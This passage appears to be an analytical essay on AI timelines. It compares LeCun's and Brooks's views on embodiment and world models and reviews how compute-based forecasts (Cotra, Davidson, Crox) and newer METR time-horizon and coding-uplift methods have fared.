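A simpler explanation is that researchers had much more text to train on than records of physical action. LeCun has a calculation about this, which IT之家 reports. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At about three bytes each, that is up to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second:

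16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second = 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that text captures too little of the world to produce human-level AI. But if a child and a language model take in about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why they learn such different things. The bytes also aren't directly comparable, because much of what a child sees repeats what was there a moment earlier, whereas text contains only what a writer chose to include. And people born blind develop human intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes.

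Research by LeCun's own group at Meta suggests that watching more video isn't enough to match a young child's abilities. Its video model V-JEPA 2, published in June 2025, was trained on over a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is a tiny part of what a four-year-old can do.

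Records of what a robot did and what happened next seem to be scarcer and more useful than video. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded at tidying unfamiliar homes, as one would expect if a lack of varied data had been holding robots back.

Brooks doubts that more data will be enough. In his January 2026 scorecard, he distinguishes a *situated* robot, which responds to the world, from an *embodied* one, which also has to deal with forces on its body. He thinks current training methods ignore those forces and treat robots as "just apps with legs and arms". His example is the suction gripper, which has become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles. The soft cup adapts to an object's shape, so the software only has to choose where to place it. Robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly, and he writes that learning methods have failed to speed this up.

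Robots have recently become better at handling objects, in some cases without any force sensing, which weakens Brooks's argument. He is more convincing about elder care. A robot that helps a frail person out of a bath has to control how hard it pushes and pulls, and respond when the person grabs it for support. In mid-2026, Brooks could point to no solid demonstration of a robot helping someone in and out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. He has a commercial interest in the debate, since his company, Robust AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories.

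### Learning from what people wrote

Text also has the advantage of recording thinking that people have already done. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn some of the reasoning that produced it. This allowed language models to skip the animal stages. Animals evolved to see, move and feed themselves long before any of them could talk, because each generation had to survive, whereas a language model doesn't have to survive on its own during training. The order in which abilities evolved therefore reflects what kept animals alive as well as how hard each ability was to produce.

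On this explanation, models should be good at things people write down and worse at things they rarely describe, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass. That is broadly what happened. One might also expect models not to surpass the people they imitate. IT之家 mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models can't replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. He thinks AI systems should be able to run simulations with a virtual body, so they gain an intuition for physical reality before deriving formulas or writing code.

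The Riemann proof is strong evidence against Zahavy's view, at least in mathematics, because Claude helped prove a hypothesis people had failed to prove for 167 years. It also shows that learning from human text doesn't limit a model to what people already know.

Computers can also check a proof or run a program quickly, so a model can go beyond imitation in mathematics and programming by practising on a huge number of problems and learning from the attempts that work. A robot can practise as quickly only in simulation, and its skills then have to carry over to real objects. AI therefore tends to gain an ability early if there are many written examples of it and the results are easy to check, regardless of when the ability evolved.

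### Does AI still have to pass the cat stage?

LeCun accepts that language models are useful and can pass exams, but he thinks they lack a *world model*, which predicts what the world will be like after an action. A machine with a world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Moravec wanted his monkeylike robot to do much the same by rehearsing its actions in a simulation. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* presents this as an attempt to solve Moravec's paradox.

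Several examples support LeCun's description of current machines. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky describes a cat that finds its way along window ledges and pounces on prey. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that LeCun himself cited the continued lack of household robots and of cars that could drive themselves anywhere without human help.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how much human help a machine can still need when something unusual happens, whereas a mouse has to cope with surprises alone. Brooks describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that left many traffic lights dark. The cars' software could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but it sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm this first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, so waiting cars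 blocked intersections. Waymo had deliberately made the cars cautious, and has since changed the software to be more decisive in power cuts.

LeCun also has new experimental evidence. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, an article for the French site Numerama, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October. They say it shows that a small model trained on well-chosen data can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than size. It doesn't show that such a model could do what a cat does, because acting in the world takes more than a good picture of it.

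Brooks agrees that world models are worth pursuing but thinks people use the term for whatever suits them. He is especially scathing about plans to learn world models by having AI play video games. A game's code already contains a model of the geometry and some simple physics, so he thinks it would be easier to read or license the code than to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting that model with machine learning.

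Whether AI still has to pass the cat stage depends on what "human-level" includes. If it includes everything people do with their bodies, then a human-level machine needs many of a cat's skills by definition, and nothing could prove LeCun wrong. If it means only human reasoning, we already know from language models that the cat stage is unnecessary.

His November claim about text is narrower and harder to test, because many leading models, such as Kimi K2.5, now train on images as well as text. A more useful test is whether language models can gain physical skills without a new kind of world model. By the November 2026 humanoid test, they had gained some, such as navigation, but few of the skills needed for household chores.

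## How the compute forecasts fared, and what timelines methods use now

Cotra never assumed that AI would pass through a cat stage, so the early arrival of abstract reasoning doesn't count against her forecast. Her median date for transformative AI, about 2050, has held up less well. By February 2026, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most estimates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra herself had already moved to 2040 in 2022. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the date itself yet, but researchers have since measured the few growth rates it depended on.

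### Two revisions of the model

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a more detailed model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). He made two main changes. Cotra had let hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, but Davidson made both depend on research spending, which rises in his model as AI becomes more useful. He also let AI do some of the research, which produces better AI sooner. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of the mental work in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and AI able to do 40% about 1.8 times. According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

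Davidson still needed a threshold, so he assumed that it would take 10^36 FLOP, using 2020 algorithms, to train AI to do every cognitive task as well as a professional. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less training compute.

That second guess was based partly on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee perhaps couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks however well it was trained. A network three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes roughly ten times the compute, so the gap might be only tenfold. Davidson recognized that this argument is weak because it puts intelligence on a single scale. AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might do a fifth of human work long before it could do the rest.

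The forecast depends heavily on the compute threshold. In a comment, Kokotajlo reported getting explosive progress in mid-2028 from Davidson's model after lowering the threshold from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP and making two smaller changes.

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) put measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. The table compares the yearly growth factors, where 1.9 means growth of 90% a year.

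| What grows | Davidson's settings | Crox's update |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | about 1.9 | about 2.5 |
| Computing power per dollar | very slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | left out | not a separate factor |
| Physical training compute | about 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.2 | about 3 |
| Effective compute (total) | about 2.5 | about 12 |

The measured factors are not quite consistent. Epoch AI's headline figures were 2.6 for spending and 4.6 for physical compute, but multiplying 2.6 by the price factor of 1.35 gives only 3.5. Longer training runs could account for the remaining factor of 1.3. Crox notes that the price figure also depends on which years are measured. Alexander, who counts run length separately, multiplies 3.6 for physical compute by 3.0 for algorithms to get 10.7.

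Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model moved full automation of the economy from about 2040, Crox's figure for the original model, to 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates account for only about half of that change, because on their own they moved the date to late 2034, although Alexander writes that Crox got 2030 by recalculating the model with Epoch AI's numbers.

The rest came from a lower threshold. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective training compute at about 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes a millionfold increase in compute. Crox used this to extrapolate from the 2024 models to full automation and got 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's average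 over several scenarios was 2030.

Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, but starting from 1% would raise the threshold only two and a half times, to 5 × 10^32. The calculation hardly uses evidence about brains. Animal brain size is one of seven considerations behind Davidson's millionfold gap, and the rest of the threshold comes from a judgement about what AI could do in 2024.

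### How faster growth shortens the wait

For a fixed gap between the compute available and the compute required, the wait is easy to calculate:

years = orders of magnitude in the gap ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10^34, which is 11 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude each year and closes the gap in about 20 years (11 ÷ 0.56), by 2040. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude each year and closes the gap in under 11 years, by 2031.

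Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth per year, but he also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox's figure for Davidson, 2.5-fold per year, is closer to Cotra's long-run trends, which give 8,000-fold growth per decade, or about 2.5-fold per year. The table shows both Alexander's and Crox's figures.

| Gap | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
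|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 10 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 28 years | 20 years | 11 years |

Algorithmic progress made the largest difference. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Changing only that number to 3 raises total annual growth from 2.5 times to 5.8 times and cuts the longest wait in the table from 28 years to 14.

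Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the threshold. If the threshold is too low by a factor of ten, the date is two and a half years too early at the slow rate and one year too early at the fast rate. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians were about 13 years apart under her trends, but are five years apart with growth of 10.7 times a year.

### One bad input or a bad method?

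Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound, but one badly wrong input made the result wrong. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as she had expected when many people doubted it. Her projections of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the score of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that nobody has trained. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become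 an easy task. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of her forecast.

One commenter suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast, and suggested that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose the rate because only one suitable study existed. That isn't quite right, because she also considered a 2013 review of six other areas, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. But the bias is impossible to prove, and Cotra published her reasons for slowing the rate.

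In a reply on LessWrong, one writer argued that Alexander was still defending the method too much. The writer said that multiplying rough guesses works well when each is within a factor of about two, since the errors partly cancel, but not when nobody understands one of the quantities. The writer thought the evolution anchor should have been a warning. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the date. The writer compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes the Second Coming at one end of the range and the arrival of aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel, but people would stop trusting the economist's estimates for the middle of the range.

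The comparison is a little unfair, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Still, the cancellation is not evidence for or against the middle anchors.

The reply is more persuasive about how AI improved. Since 2024, companies have gained a lot from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute when they run. The writer estimated that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A forecast based on training compute would have missed this source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning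 models.

Alexander considers this a kink in the trend, too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. A commenter on the reply agreed that it was limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. So Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but scaling existing methods brought the date forward more than any new paradigm did.

### What the record has tested

The evidence so far is mostly about how fast effective compute grows. There is much less evidence about how much compute is enough, which is what comparisons with the brain were meant to estimate.

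By a rough calculation, AI has covered little of Cotra's range. Crox's estimate of 10^27 FLOP for late 2024 is relative to 2022 algorithms. Relative to 2020 algorithms, which Cotra's anchors use, it is about 10^28, the median of her lifetime anchor. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since late 2024, the largest training runs of late 2026 are at about 10^30. The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low.

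No training run has reached her other anchors yet. At the same growth rate, the largest run would pass the short-horizon median of 10^32 in late 2028, the medium-horizon median in early 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2033. If AI transforms the economy around one of those dates, the brain estimate will look accurate, though the match could still be luck.

Alexander thinks the anchor with a horizon of seconds has already failed, because data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, show that models now complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon was the length of a training example, while METR measures how long a task takes a person. Models trained on short examples may still manage long tasks, so METR's results don't show which training horizon was right.

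David Schneider-Joseph found a different problem with the brain anchor, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's adjustment for the inefficiency of human designs was about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph noted that most of the comparisons behind it, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have got nearly the same answer.

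Cotra's model starts from the algorithmic efficiency of 2020 and adds later progress. If the comparisons can't distinguish 2020 from 2000, they can't be used to set that starting point. Even at her own slow rate, algorithms become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient in 20 years, so the starting point could be off by that much. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

### Measuring tasks instead of brains

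Newer forecasts mostly rely on direct measurements of AI's progress. METR gives AI systems tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A system's *time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023.

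AI progress can exceed even very recent forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. When Alexander wrote his review in February, models were approaching a time horizon of one day.

To extrapolate the trend, suppose the best models had a horizon of 27 hours at the end of 2026 and that horizon kept doubling every 131 days. A working month is about 170 hours, or 2.7 doublings from 27 hours, so models would reach it around December 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, so they would reach it in spring 2029. At the slower doubling time of 196 days, they would reach it in spring 2030.

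It is hard to know which horizon is long enough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model released that December by the AI Futures team, which had written *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. The team traces its approach back through Davidson and Cotra to Kurzweil and Moravec, but repeats the mistaken claim that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. The new model no longer uses the brain to set the threshold. It forecasts an *automated coder*, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching that level would take.

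By the summer of 2026, the same team said this method had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier as compute grows. A commenter on the earlier model found that this setting was crucial. If the time horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, the model didn't predict an automated coder until 2042.

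### Forecasting from how much AI helps programmers

The team now prefers to start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

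The threshold matters much less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the team's full model, delays the date by only three or four months. But the forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, and measurements of it differ. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The table applies Kokotajlo's other two numbers to different starting points.

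| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

The team's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This method also requires a guess at how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. Their agreement is weak support for the date, since he chose the inputs for all three. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concedes that it may have been biased toward its existing views.

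It also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened and found that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would come in mid-2027. The scenario's predictions about coding did well, but its prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by now apparently hasn't come true.

Measuring the speed-up from AI's results is also difficult. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) notes that this measure always lags, because faster progress becomes visible only once it has produced a better model. Researchers also have to separate AI's contribution from those of people and additional compute. Reports of individual discoveries made with AI don't solve this, because people publicise successes more than failures.

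### The input that is still uncertain

The rate of algorithmic progress, the largest source of error in Cotra's forecast, is still uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year uses data that end in 2023 and cover only *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

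With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, a gap of five orders of magnitude takes about five years to close if algorithms improve threefold a year, and two to three years if they improve 16-fold to 60-fold a year. But the higher figures measure how much less compute developers need each year to match a capability that already exists. Some of that gain may come from training on the outputs of stronger models, which doesn't help the leading developer.

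Other evidence makes a high rate harder to explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study in which five common refinements to language models together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. These included better tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. Most of the progress must come from other sources, such as larger design changes or better training data.

Cotra's successors have made this uncertainty easier to see, but the disagreement between 3 and 60 is larger than the one between her figure and Epoch AI's.

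### Who has been too slow, and why dates could still slip

Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks too slow and too confident. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the median forecast made in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had called the model overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Cotra had better data by January 2026, but the predictions she made that month seemed too slow to her within weeks.

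This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that expect a sudden slowdown without explaining it. But forecasters sometimes expect too much even on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters predicted a score of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best result was closer to 80%. Crox's aggressive scenario had AI able to do all economic tasks by the end of 2026, which it can't.

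The best argument for later dates is that physical limits could slow the growth of compute. Crox estimated that energy shortages could start to constrain training at about 10^29 FLOP of physical compute, and chip and data shortages at about 10^30. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25, so growth of four to five times a year would reach the energy limit around 2029. Money could become a limit at about the same time, since the necessary data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Crox therefore assumed that the growth of physical compute would slow from 4 times a year to 2.5 times by about 2030.

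Companies' spending shows no sign of this yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't budgets for single training runs, but they are growing far faster than the doubling every two years that Cotra expected after 2025.

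Fast growth in compute makes an early date more likely, but it also uses up the easy increases sooner. A slowdown would matter most if the true threshold is high. If physical compute stopped growing when three orders of magnitude were still needed, algorithms improving threefold a year would take more than six years to close the gap, compared with about three years at present rates. Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

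Another reason for caution, according to Davidson, is that automating some tasks may be weak evidence that the rest can be automated. Machines have taken over perhaps 80% of the mental tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in farming, but the methods used came nowhere near automating all of those tasks. AI could likewise do a large share of today's work and still lack something the remaining tasks require.

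Physical work is the most obvious candidate. METR's trend comes largely from software, where practice is easy, so even a very long time horizon in programming doesn't show when a machine will be able to do the laundry. Forecasts for an automated coder don't need robots, but forecasts for the whole economy do. Even in Crox's central scenario, in which researchers solve the main problems of robotics by the end of 2028, robots are still in short supply and many people earn their living by doing physical work for AI.
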